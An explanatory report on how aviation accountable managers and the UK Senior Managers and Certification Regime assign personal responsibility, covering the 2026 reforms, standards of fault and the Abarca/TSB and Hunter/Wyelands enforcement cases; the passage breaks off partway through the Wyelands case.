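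The UK CAA's guidance is meant to prevent gaps in responsibility between managers. Under *AMC1 145.A.30(b)(1) Personnel requirements*, a maintenance firm should assign each function to one nominated person. Under *AMC1 21.A.145(c)(2) and (4) Approval requirements*, a manufacturer should define its managers' duties so that together they cover every responsibility, and should send each manager's credentials to the regulator. Sommerville's responsibility modelling is a way to find the same kind of gap. The accountable manager can delegate tasks but remains responsible for them.

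An airline's compliance monitoring manager checks whether everyone is following the rules. This manager can go anywhere in the organisation and cannot be one of the nominated persons whose work is being checked. Auditors also must not audit their own work. The compliance monitoring manager has direct access to the accountable manager. Without it, bad news about flight operations might reach the accountable manager only through the head of flight operations, who has reasons to play it down.

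The separation is weaker in small organisations. An airline with 20 or fewer full-time staff can usually let its accountable manager monitor compliance too, if they are competent to do it. The accountable manager then has nobody independent, apart from the regulator, to point out their mistakes.

### What the regulator can do

Regulators sort the problems they discover, called findings, into two levels. A level 2 finding is a breach that could lower safety, and the organisation initially gets up to three months to fix it. A level 1 finding is a significant breach that does lower safety or seriously endangers a flight. The UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* counts "the lack of an accountable manager" as level 1, along with forging documents and refusing to let inspectors in. After a level 1 finding, the regulator must immediately act to prohibit or limit the organisation's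 activities, and can suspend or revoke its certificate.

In practice the regulator has some discretion. An accountable manager might die or resign without warning, and grounding an airline the same day would not necessarily make anyone safer. The UK CAA's *Airworthiness finding level and safety severity guidance* says the regulator may first consider the risks and whether temporary measures will cover the gap until a new manager is available.

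A regulator can detect an empty post more easily than a bad accountable manager. There is no specific finding for an accountable manager who does not understand the operation, so the regulator would have to find the results, such as too few mechanics or a string of unresolved faults, and act on those. If an organisation does not fix a level 2 finding in time, the regulator raises it to level 1.

These sanctions fall on the organisation. Its accountable manager may well lose their job if the airline stops flying, and other laws may allow a prosecution, but the rules described here set no fine or ban for the individual. They also don't specify how much care an accountable manager must take to avoid blame. Of the five parts of a regime, aviation is strong on the map, the person and the power, but it leaves the standard of fault and the personal sanction largely to other laws.

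### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Unclear responsibility for airworthiness contributed to the loss of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, on 2 September 2006. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded before the crew could reach the airfield at Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board.

The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out why. He published *The Nimrod Review*, subtitled "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities", in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe near the root of the right wing. The hazard had built up in stages. The pipe was part of the original design in 1969, a cooling system added in 1979 kept it hot for more of each flight, and in 1989 the RAF permanently fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment.

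The RAF's best chance to catch the problem came between 2001 and 2005, when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe to use. Haddon-Cave called this one "a lamentable job from start to finish". Three organisations had a part in it:

- BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. The hot pipe was one of the hazards it had not dealt with.
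- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team was the customer. Its leader delegated the work to an inexperienced safety manager and did not supervise it adequately.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It supported signing off the safety case without properly checking BAE's work.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years. The safety case appeared to provide three layers of protection, but each layer relied on the others, just as the testers of the lost military satellite relied on one another.

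The ministry formally delegated responsibility for airworthiness by letter, and the project team's leader held one of these letters. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry merged the three armed services' support organisations and reorganised repeatedly. From 2000 the merged organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave blamed the reorganisations for diluting responsibility for airworthiness across a system too complicated to manage well, and the financial targets for taking attention away from safety.

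He criticised ten people by name: five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Naming them was a retrospective answer to the problem of many hands. He also wanted an independent regulator and a much simpler chain of responsibility, so that it would be clear beforehand who had to act.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and introduced duty holders, who are personally responsible for risks to life from the flying under their command. There are three levels. A delivery duty holder is typically the commander of an air station. An operating duty holder is a more senior officer responsible for a group of aircraft types or units, and the senior duty holder is the head of the service. Each must make sure that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who can't do that has to stop the flying or refer the risk to the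 level above.

Unlike accountable managers, duty holders may not control the money needed to make something safe. A station commander, for example, can ground an aircraft but cannot pay to redesign its fuel system. Commanders are meant to pass such risks up to a senior officer who can get the money, and who cannot later claim not to have known. This is slower than having the budget themselves, and it works only if commanders are willing to report that they cannot make something safe.

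The military also uses the civil model for companies that maintain its aircraft. *RA4806 Issue 10* requires them to have an accountable manager for maintenance and warns against confusing that post with the accountable manager for military flying.

### Accountable on paper

The accountable manager of a civil airline can also lack control. On 10 February 2011 a small airliner from Belfast crashed in fog at Cork on its third attempt to land, killing six of the 12 people on board. Manx2 had sold the tickets, a second company had supplied the aircraft and the pilots, and a Spanish airline called Flightline held the operating certificate. Flightline was therefore legally responsible for the flight, and European rules at the time required it to have an accountable manager.

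Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit reported in 2014 that the crew had descended below the height at which they should have abandoned the landing, and had then lost control of the aircraft. It also listed tiredness, an inappropriate pairing of pilots, and inadequate oversight of the remote operation by both Flightline and the Spanish authorities. Flightline had the power to stop the flights, but it knew too little about how its partners were running them. In guidance from 2017, EASA recommends that only one party should be responsible for each aspect of a contracted arrangement. That would help with confusion about who does what, but not with an accountable manager who does not check how contractors are running the operation.

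Lack of time can be as harmful as lack of information. In May 2005 an airliner operated by Transair hit a hill while approaching Lockhart River in Queensland, killing all 15 people on board. Transair's chief pilot was also its managing director, so he had all the formal authority he needed, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that his workload was too heavy. British guidance allows one person to hold several posts, but under the UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.AOC.135(a) Personnel requirements*, regulators should consider whether the person has the competence and capacity for all of them.

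Investigators study organisations after something has gone wrong, so these cases are not evidence of how common such managers are. But they show that a regulator cannot learn much from an accountable manager's name and CV. The regulator would need to ask the manager what the biggest current risks are, when they last refused or delayed an operation, and how they would find out if a contractor was cutting corners.

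### How much credit the rule deserves

The timing of the US rule is a reason for caution about giving accountable managers some of the credit for how safe commercial flying has become. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without an accident that killed more than one person on board. That period ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA did not issue its rule on accountable executives until 2015, six years into the safe period, and airlines had until 2018 to comply.

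The dates don't show whether making a manager accountable prevented crashes, because some airlines had already tried safety management systems in an FAA pilot project, and federal rules already required airlines to have qualified managers for operations, maintenance and safety. Engines had also become more reliable, cockpit systems warned pilots about high ground and other aircraft, simulators let crews practise emergencies, and airlines had learned a lot from incident reports. Any of these improvements could have prevented crashes regardless of who was accountable.

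There is also no good comparison group, because every approved airline in Europe has an accountable manager. Countries that enforce the rule well probably also have better inspectors, airports and air traffic control, so comparing countries would not isolate the rule's effect.

The American extension to charter and air tour operators could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare those operators' accident rates before and after May 2027 with the rates for private flights that the rule does not cover. But they would be testing a whole safety management system, including hazard analysis, audits and confidential reporting, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from having a named executive.

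## How the UK Senior Managers Regime divides responsibility

While an airline has one accountable manager, a large British bank has a dozen or more senior managers, each with a written list of responsibilities. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) took this form because politicians who examined British banking after the 2008 financial crisis found that very few of its many powerful executives accepted responsibility for what had gone wrong.

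### The accountability firewall

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders at several banks had rigged LIBOR, an interest rate used to price loans around the world. The commission found in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that top bankers had escaped blame for failures under their management by claiming ignorance or pointing to a collective decision. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* describes senior figures as having sheltered behind an "accountability firewall".

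These excuses were hard to disprove because they were often true. The head of a bank with tens of thousands of staff cannot know about every trade, and committees made many of the decisions, an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

Under Britain's earlier Approved Persons Regime, the regulator vetted bankers before they took certain posts but had no full record of what each was in charge of. After a failure, it had to work this out from minutes and emails. Andrew Tyrie, the Commission's chairman, said that "personal accountability is little more than an illusion in many parts of banking" (Pioneers Post, *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture*, 2013).

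The Commission wanted banks to assign their most important responsibilities to specific senior people in advance. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2013, and the SMCR began for banks in March 2016. It now covers insurers and most other regulated financial firms. Two regulators run it, and banks and insurers answer to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks at how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

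### The rewriting of the regime

The government and the regulators are simplifying the SMCR in stages. In Phase 1, the regulators changed rules they could change without Parliament. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026 and some on 10 July, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

Bigger changes need a new law. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would move much of the regime's detail from statute into rulebooks that the regulators can change more easily. The Bill has passed the House of Lords but is not yet law. The Commons received it on 15 September, and it was at committee stage there on 27 November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026).

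On 22 October the regulators opened their Phase 2 consultations on how they would use the freedom the Bill gives them. Responses are due by 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and proposes to bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the Bill in time.

### Functions and prescribed responsibilities

A senior manager is someone who performs a senior management function. The law defines this as managing an aspect of a firm's affairs that could have serious consequences for the firm, or for business or other interests in the UK. The regulators turn this definition into a numbered list of roles, including the chief executive, the chair of the board, the chairs of its main committees, and the heads of finance, risk and internal audit. One person can hold several functions.

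The list also includes some people outside the bank. An executive at a parent company, perhaps in New York or Frankfurt, needs approval as a "group entity senior manager" if they have significant influence over how the British firm runs its regulated business. Without this role, a British chief executive could blame head office, which would be beyond the regulators' reach.

In Phase 1 the PRA extended the role to controllers (people with a large ownership stake) who influence the firm's day-to-day management. Some firms worried that anyone who set strategy for a global group would now count as a UK senior manager. The PRA replied in *PS12/26* (2026) that it is interested in people who carry out the strategy in the UK firm or can otherwise affect the firm's safety. The PRA can also name a group senior manager whom the firm has left out, though it expects to do so only in exceptional circumstances.

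Job titles alone would leave gaps, because two banks may give a chief risk officer quite different work. The regulators therefore publish a second list, of prescribed responsibilities, and banks must assign each one to a senior manager. These include countering financial crime, protecting clients' assets and complying with the rules on outsourcing. Small banks have a shorter list. One prescribed responsibility is maintaining the responsibilities map, the bank's record of who does what.

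A bank must also make sure that someone has overall responsibility for each activity the second list doesn't cover. If that person holds no other senior management function, they need approval for a catch-all role called "other overall responsibility". Since July 2026, holders of this role have been able to take on a wider range of prescribed responsibilities.

Some firms want fewer senior management functions. The government had planned to change the law to allow this, but then concluded that the regulators already had the power to reduce the number. Some of the people it consulted warned that cutting too many roles would leave gaps in responsibility or overload the remaining managers. Gaps and overload are two of the six weaknesses that Sommerville's responsibility modelling is used to find.

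### Statements and the map

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for. The bank sends it to the regulator with the application for approval and updates it when the job changes significantly. The responsibilities map shows how the whole bank is organised, including its reporting lines, committees and the division of responsibilities among named people.

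The two documents can be checked against each other. If the map assigns complaints handling to the head of retail banking but that person's statement does not mention it, either the map is wrong or the manager has not been told. Neither document shows whether the manager has the time, information or staff to do the work.

Before April 2026, banks had to send the regulators a new version after each significant change. Now they have six months to do so, and need to send only the latest version if there have been several changes. The PRA kept its rule that both documents must be comprehensive and up to date "at all times", so a bank must still update its own copy before sending it. But the regulator's copy could be out of date for months, and if a post changes hands twice in that time, the regulator may never receive the statement of the person who held it in between. The bank would need to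 keep that statement to show who was in charge when something went wrong.

The Bill would remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide when firms need them. Firms complained about having to revise them for temporary delegations, interim cover and changed reporting lines. Others said the law prevents firms from diluting responsibilities, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The regulators show no sign of wanting to abolish the statements, but a future regulator could more easily weaken a rule in its own rulebook than a duty set in statute.

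### Fitness and approval

A bank must satisfy itself that a candidate is fit and proper before putting them forward. It considers their honesty, reputation, competence and personal finances. It gets a criminal record check and asks previous employers for references.

References matter because a banker under investigation can resign before the employer reaches a conclusion. Under the PRA's new guidance, the former employer should consider whether to mention an unfinished investigation if it has reasonable grounds to believe the misconduct took place. Two respondents objected that this could break employment law, but the PRA said firms must take their legal duties into account.

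The regulators then make their own assessment, and may interview the candidate. They can refuse the application or approve it with conditions. The law gives them three months to decide, which the Bill would cut to two. The PRA's median time for deciding these cases has already fallen, from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

Phase 1 relaxed some of the checks. A criminal record check is now valid for six months instead of three, and a senior manager moving to another senior role in the same group no longer needs a new one. The regulators also changed the 12-week rule, which lets someone without approval cover an unexpected vacancy. Previously, the regulator had to approve a successor within the 12 weeks. Now the bank only has to submit a complete application by then, and the stand-in can stay while the regulator considers it.

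Under the current three-month limit, an unapproved person could run a bank's technology or finances for almost six months. Several firms had asked for 24 to 26 weeks just to apply. The PRA refused, because firms should have successors ready and gaps in accountability could make them less safe. It also applied the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins, who had previously been exempt.

The Bill would change the approval process more substantially by letting the regulators choose some senior roles for which a firm would only have to notify them of an appointment, not seek their approval. The firm would vet candidates itself. The new manager would have the same duties as one the regulator had approved, and the regulator could still act if it later had doubts about the manager. It could also require a particular firm to keep seeking approval.

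According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a firm could not apply for approval of an appointment if it was able to use the notification route instead. A board that wanted the regulator's opinion of such a candidate would therefore have no formal way to get it.

### Conduct rules

The conduct rules are short standards of behaviour that apply to almost everyone in a bank except support staff such as cleaners and caterers. They require people to act with integrity, take due care, be open with the regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards in markets.

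Senior managers must follow four more rules. They must take reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation. They must delegate only to suitable people and oversee their work. They must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know.

Under the rule on delegation, a senior manager can hand over a task but then has a personal duty to find out how it is going, so ignorance is much less of an excuse than it was. In Leveson's terms, the rule requires managers to get feedback as well as give commands.

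Firms must currently tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule. Firms said that this covers trivial cases and that they don't know what the regulators do with the information. The Bill would remove this duty from the law, along with the duty to train staff on the rules. Under the Phase 2 proposals, firms would report most junior staff only if the case ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. Separate reporting rules for senior managers would continue.

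This would remove a lot of paperwork, but a large number of minor cases can reveal a problem. Twenty mild warnings on one trading desk might point to a poor manager, and under the new rules the regulator would probably not hear about any of them.

### The certification tier

Some people below the senior managers, such as traders and mortgage advisers, could still do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The regulators do not approve these people, but the firm must assess whether each is fit and proper, issue a certificate and repeat the assessment every year. One senior manager holds the prescribed responsibility for making sure this happens.

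About 139,000 people hold certified roles, and they perform some 261,000 certification functions, or nearly two each, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Under the Phase 1 changes, a person with overlapping roles no longer needs a separate certificate for each. The PRA also clarified that firms can use existing systems, such as staff appraisals, for the annual assessment.

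Phase 2 would abolish the certificates. Firms would still have to check that staff in these jobs are competent and suitable, but would no longer have to certify them every year. Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation favoured removing certification from the law, and several called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. A small minority thought certification encourages personal accountability among people below the top level, and that standards would slip without it, particularly at smaller firms.

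Certification is the least important part of the regime for addressing diffused responsibility, because a certificate shows only that a person is fit for a job. The senior managers' statements divide up the work and settle who must act, and they would remain in place if certificates were abolished. Opponents of abolishing certificates may still be right that some firms will check less carefully.

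### Tracing a computer migration

Suppose a bank plans to move five million customers' accounts from an old computer system to a new one that a supplier has built and will run. If the move goes badly, customers may be unable to pay their rent or see their balances. The British bank TSB had a failure of this kind in 2018.

A supervisor who wants to know who is responsible looks up technology on the map and finds the chief operations officer, whose senior management function covers the bank's internal operations and technology. A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation Authority Publishes Policy Statement on Strengthening Individual Accountability in Banking* (2017) reported that the PRA created this function in 2017 and gave it the prescribed responsibility for meeting the rules on outsourcing. The chief operations officer's statement should confirm both. In this bank, one person is therefore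 accountable for the new system and for managing the supplier.

Other senior managers have narrower duties in the same project:

| Senior manager | Responsibility on the map | What that means for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Chief operations officer | Technology, operations and outsourcing | Make sure that the system and the supplier are ready |
| Head of retail banking | Branches, call centres and current accounts | Warn customers and have enough staff to help them |
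| Chief risk officer | Risk management | Challenge the evidence that it is safe to go ahead |
| Head of internal audit | Internal audit | Check independently that the project's controls work |
| Chair of the board's risk committee | Running that committee | Make sure that directors examine the main risks |

The chief operations officer gives the daily work to a programme director, who is not a senior manager. The director's team assumes that the supplier has tested the system with a full day's payments, and the supplier assumes that the bank has. The system cannot cope on its first morning. The groups that shared the testing for the lost military satellite made the same mistake.

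Under the old regime, each group could have blamed the other. The map shows that the chief operations officer should have made sure somebody ran the test, although it does not prevent the misunderstanding. The officer is at fault if they did not take reasonable steps, such as asking for the test results. The programme director and the supplier may also be to blame, but the regulator can tell whom to question first without sorting out everyone's contribution.

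Now suppose the chief operations officer falls seriously ill three months before the move. A deputy can step in under the 12-week rule, but the bank cannot give prescribed responsibilities to someone who has not been approved, so the outsourcing responsibility has to go to another senior manager, perhaps the chief executive. For the rest of the project, one person runs the technology and another answers for the rules on using the supplier. The bank must update its map immediately, but it has up to six months to send the new version to the regulators, and the migration may be over by then.

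The map also shows who is responsible for something more clearly than who has the power to act on it. If the board has promised investors that the move will happen in November, the chief operations officer may not feel able to delay it. The regulators expect senior managers to have enough authority and resources for their responsibilities, but they have no equivalent of aviation's detailed test of who controls the money. A useful statement for this project would therefore specify who can postpone the move, and the supervisor would be wise to ask whether that person has postponed anything before.

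### Shared roles and committees

A bank should normally give each prescribed responsibility to one person. Two people can share one if the bank has a good reason, such as a job share or a handover. Each of them is then accountable for all of it, because splitting it between them would recreate the problem the regime is meant to solve.

The volunteer's dilemma shows how much this helps. With two people and no penalty, each waits with probability *c*/*b*, the cost of acting divided by its benefit. If both also face a penalty *s* when neither acts, and *q* is the chance that the other person waits, then waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*) − *sq*. Acting is still worth *b* − *c*. The two are equal when

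*q* = *c*/(*b* + *s*)

If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, a penalty as large as the benefit cuts the chance that neither person acts from about 6% to less than 2%. Holding both people fully accountable therefore makes a gap less likely but doesn't eliminate it, whereas having a single owner would. In practice, two people in a job share can also talk to each other, unlike the players in the game.

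A bank can also divide a job between executives. One might run technology for ordinary customers and another for the investment bank. This is often sensible, since one executive may not understand both. But the two systems may depend on the same network, and Leplat found that accidents are common at such boundaries. One of the two executives' statements of responsibilities therefore needs to cover the network.

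Banks can still use committees, and their directors still make many decisions collectively and have duties in company law as a board. But a committee cannot be a senior manager, though its chair can be, and is responsible for running it properly. In the migration example, a steering committee might vote to go ahead, but the chief operations officer would still answer for the readiness of the system and for what the committee was told about it.

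Under the regime, executives can therefore still take awkward decisions to large meetings and keep uninformative minutes, practices that were part of the firewall. But "the committee decided" is no longer an adequate defence, because the regulator now asks what one person did within their own area.

### Halving the burden

The government, the PRA and the FCA want to cut the burden of the SMCR by 50% while keeping individual accountability strong. They argue that a decade of experience has shown which requirements create work with little benefit. Large firms carry out thousands of certification assessments a year, which involve managers and compliance staff as well as personnel departments. Slow approvals leave posts empty. Some firms also told the Treasury that personal accountability deters candidates from abroad, especially Americans, although simpler forms would do little to change that.

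The FCA estimates that the Phase 2 proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they now spend complying with the regime. That implies a current cost of roughly £434 million a year. The FCA estimates the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion, after one-off costs of £61.7 million.

Discounting the annual savings at 3.5%, the rate British officials generally use, and subtracting the one-off costs gives almost exactly the same figure. The estimate therefore seems to leave out the cost of any extra misconduct or mismanagement, which is very hard to predict but may not be zero. The FCA accepts that the proposals could raise risk by leaving regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It relies on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability to limit that risk.

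Most of the support for the reforms comes from the firms that would save money. The Treasury received 58 responses to its consultation, largely from financial firms and their trade associations. Recamara (2026) reported in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, wants the regulators to move faster. The firms know the paperwork best and may be right about it, but they have less reason to notice what it prevents.

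The main warnings are about appointments that firms would only have to report to regulators. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* think unsuitable people could be appointed. A minority of the Treasury's respondents worried that firms would apply different standards, and that a group's headquarters might press its British firm to accept someone unsuitable. Regulators could also lose track of how often senior people leave, and frequent departures can be an early sign of trouble.

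The most serious worry seems to be that a local board may find it hard to reject the parent company's choice of senior manager. The need for regulatory approval gives the board a good reason to hesitate. The PRA has nevertheless said that it may consider requiring only notification for some or all group entity senior managers. Starting with people whom the regulators have already approved for a similar job would make more sense, since a second full assessment is less likely to find anything new. The Bill would let the regulators make this distinction.

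### Versions in other countries

Regulators elsewhere have copied the SMCR, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes, but they have changed some important parts of the design.

| Place | Scheme | Main differences from the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Financial Accountability Regime, for banks since 2024 and for insurers and pension funds since 2025 | Regulators register accountable people without a British-style approval process. Firms must usually defer at least 40% of these people's variable pay. |
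| Ireland | Senior Executive Accountability Regime, since 2024 | The regime has covered ordinary non-executive directors since 2025. In the UK, only those with special roles, such as chairs, are senior managers. |
| Hong Kong | Managers-In-Charge, for securities firms since 2017 | The regulator named eight core functions, including information technology, and used existing law. Managers of six of them need no approval. |
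| Singapore | Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, since 2021 | The regulator set five outcomes in guidelines and left firms to decide how to achieve them. |

If the Bill passes, Britain will move somewhat closer to the Australian and Hong Kong systems, where the regulator knows who holds a post but has not always vetted them for it. Australia partly makes up for this with rules under which an accountable person who fails in their duties can lose a deferred bonus without the regulator bringing a case. British banks must also defer some bonuses, but under separate rules on pay.

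Ireland's decision about non-executive directors is harder to judge. These directors are supposed to challenge the executives. Personal accountability gives them a reason to read the papers carefully, but it may also draw them into managing the business, which would make them less independent of the executives.

Singapore's guidelines are the most flexible of the four, and a small firm can follow them without producing the documents that a British bank needs. Their weakness is enforcement, because breaking a guideline is not an offence in itself, although the Monetary Authority of Singapore can consider it when assessing how risky a firm is.

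## The reasonable-steps standard and its enforcement

A regulator can use a statement of responsibilities to identify which senior manager to question after a failure. To punish that manager, the regulator must also show that they were at fault. The usual test is whether they took reasonable steps, meaning the steps a competent person in the role would have taken to prevent the breach.

### What the regulator must prove

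Under the SMCR's duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove three things:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The senior manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach happening or continuing.

The regulator has often already established the firm's breach by fining it, and the manager's statement of responsibilities largely settles whether they were responsible for the area where the breach occurred. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must show that the manager more likely than not fell short, judging by what they knew or should have known at the time and not with hindsight.

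The regulators can also punish a manager for breaking a conduct rule. Three of the four extra conduct rules for senior managers, those on control, compliance and delegation, also require reasonable steps. In practice the regulators have relied on the conduct rules. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) noted in March that the industry was still waiting, ten years after the regime began, for an instructive case on the duty of responsibility.

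### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament originally chose a tougher test for managers. Under a 2013 law, the regulator would have had to prove only the first two points. The manager would then have been guilty of misconduct unless they showed they had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended this reversal of the burden of proof, which was due to start with the rest of the regime in March 2016.

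In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversed burden of proof, and Parliament passed the present duty the following May. The Treasury was planning to extend the regime from banks to most other financial firms, and argued that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for small ones. Bankers and their lawyers had also objected that presuming guilt was unfair and might breach human rights law, and that managers would spend their time collecting evidence to defend themselves. Critics saw the change as a concession to the banks.

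The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody can establish whether a manager asked for a test result, the gap weakens the regulator's case under the present rule, but would weaken the manager's defence under a reversed burden. Dropping the reversal therefore removed one reason to keep good records, though it made much less difference to cases with plenty of documents.

### Four standards of fault

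Other laws on executives set the standard of fault higher or lower.

| Law | What the authorities must show | Does honest ignorance help? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law | The executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct a violation, and did not | No | A year in prison for a first offence |
| SMCR duty of responsibility | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps | Only if a competent manager would also have been ignorant | Unlimited fine and a ban |
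| UK offence of causing a bank to fail (2013) | The manager knew a decision might make the bank fail, their conduct fell far below what was reasonable, and the bank failed because of it | Yes | Seven years in prison |
| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act (2002), criminal certification | The executive certified a financial report knowing that it did not meet the law's requirements | Yes | Ten years in prison, or 20 if wilful |

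The American food and drug standard comes close to strict liability, or liability without fault. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and written to him. Park's staff told him that the local vice president was dealing with the problem, but inspectors returned and found more signs of rodents. Delegating the work to people he trusted did not excuse him. An executive can avoid liability by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

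Park's fine was only $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

Prosecutors do not appear to have used the British offence of causing a bank to fail. They would have to prove that a particular decision caused a bank to fail and that the manager was aware of the risk. The American certification offence has also been difficult to prosecute. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs testified against him.

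These standards give a careful manager different incentives. Suppose a check would cut the chance of a serious breach from 10% to 2%, and the manager faces a £100,000 penalty.

- With strict liability, the check reduces the expected penalty from £10,000 to £2,000, a saving of £8,000.
- With a reasonable-steps test that the regulator applies correctly, a manager who makes the check owes nothing even if the breach happens. The saving is the full £10,000.
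- With a recklessness test, a manager who skips the check and never learns of the risk also owes nothing. The check saves them nothing, and may put them in danger by telling them about a risk that they then have to deal with.

The reasonable-steps test therefore gives managers the strongest incentive to carry out the expected check, but no incentive to do more. A second check that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would save the manager £1,000 under strict liability and nothing under reasonable steps. But strict liability punishes some people who did everything right, so good candidates may refuse the job or want more pay.

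An offence of knowingly false certification deters lying but, like a recklessness standard, gives executives little reason to find out more. Sarbanes–Oxley partly fixes this with a separate civil requirement that the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that they have evaluated the company's controls over its disclosures. They cannot truthfully sign without examining those controls.

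Nobody knows exactly which steps count as reasonable in practice. Managers have had to work it out largely from two cases, both brought by the PRA.

### Carlos Abarca and TSB

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell had bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move TSB's accounts from Lloyds' computers to a new system, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before he joined TSB.

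According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca had several warnings:

- In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer told the board that the bank still could not understand the risks in the services SABIS would provide. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts for the work.
- In the same month Abarca and other executives reported problems with services that had already moved to the new system, such as the mobile app and cash machines. Testing had missed some of the faults, and recovery was too slow.
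- In February 2018 SABIS was still developing its system for managing suppliers.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready, although some tests were unfinished. Only the day before, it had asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm in writing that they were prepared. Three had done so by the time of the letter, and the fourth did so on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations listed tests or tasks still to be done.

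Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the suppliers' confirmations critically, and he did not ask for an updated letter once the remaining tests were due to be finished. In a one-paragraph assurance on 17 April, he told the board that SABIS was prepared and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memorandum about the migration, but its papers did not include the letter from SABIS.

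TSB moved its customers the following weekend. The data arrived safely, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

The PRA found that the letter and the suppliers' confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention" and did not show that the work had been done. Abarca should have asked for better evidence and made TSB reassess SABIS after the earlier problems. His conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. Linklaters noted that this wording allows more than one acceptable course of action, and advised managers to trust what others tell them but also verify it.

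Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he believed it would not go ahead until everything was ready. He had the authority to stop the migration, but his information was poor and he did not do enough to improve it. In Leveson's terms, his process model was wrong, and he relied on feedback from the company he was supposed to be checking.

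The disruption's immediate causes were mainly configuration, capacity and coding problems. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly, but the rule he broke did not require it to prove that further questions would have uncovered those problems. The case is therefore a better guide to what a manager should ask than to how much asking would have helped.

The Abarca case also left unclear how the PRA treats shared duties. TSB had split responsibility for outsourcing between Abarca and another senior manager, and Linklaters noted that the other person did not feature in the PRA's findings.

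### Iain Hunter and Wyelands Bank

Iain Hunter was chief executive of Wyelands, a small bank. The owner of the GFG Alliance, a group of Gupta family businesses, bought it in 2016. A bank must not have more than 25% of its capital at risk with one client or a group of connected clients, because a single collapse could then make the bank fail. Clients count as connected if one controls another, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the others.

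The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes four sets of complicated deals between May 2017 and December 2018. In one, Wyelands lent five companies money to buy generators from a GFG business. The loans eventually reached £39.9 million. Wyelands did not identify the borrowers as connected to GFG, and went over the 25% limit in at least three of the four sets.

As part of their ordinary checks, staff looked for clients that controlled each other, but they had no formal procedure for finding clients that might fail together. Hunter did not explicitly make anyone responsible for finding connected clients until March 2019. Another officer of the bank had pointed out the weakness to him in writing in September 2017, and the PRA wrote to him in July 2018 about wider weaknesses in the bank's risk management.

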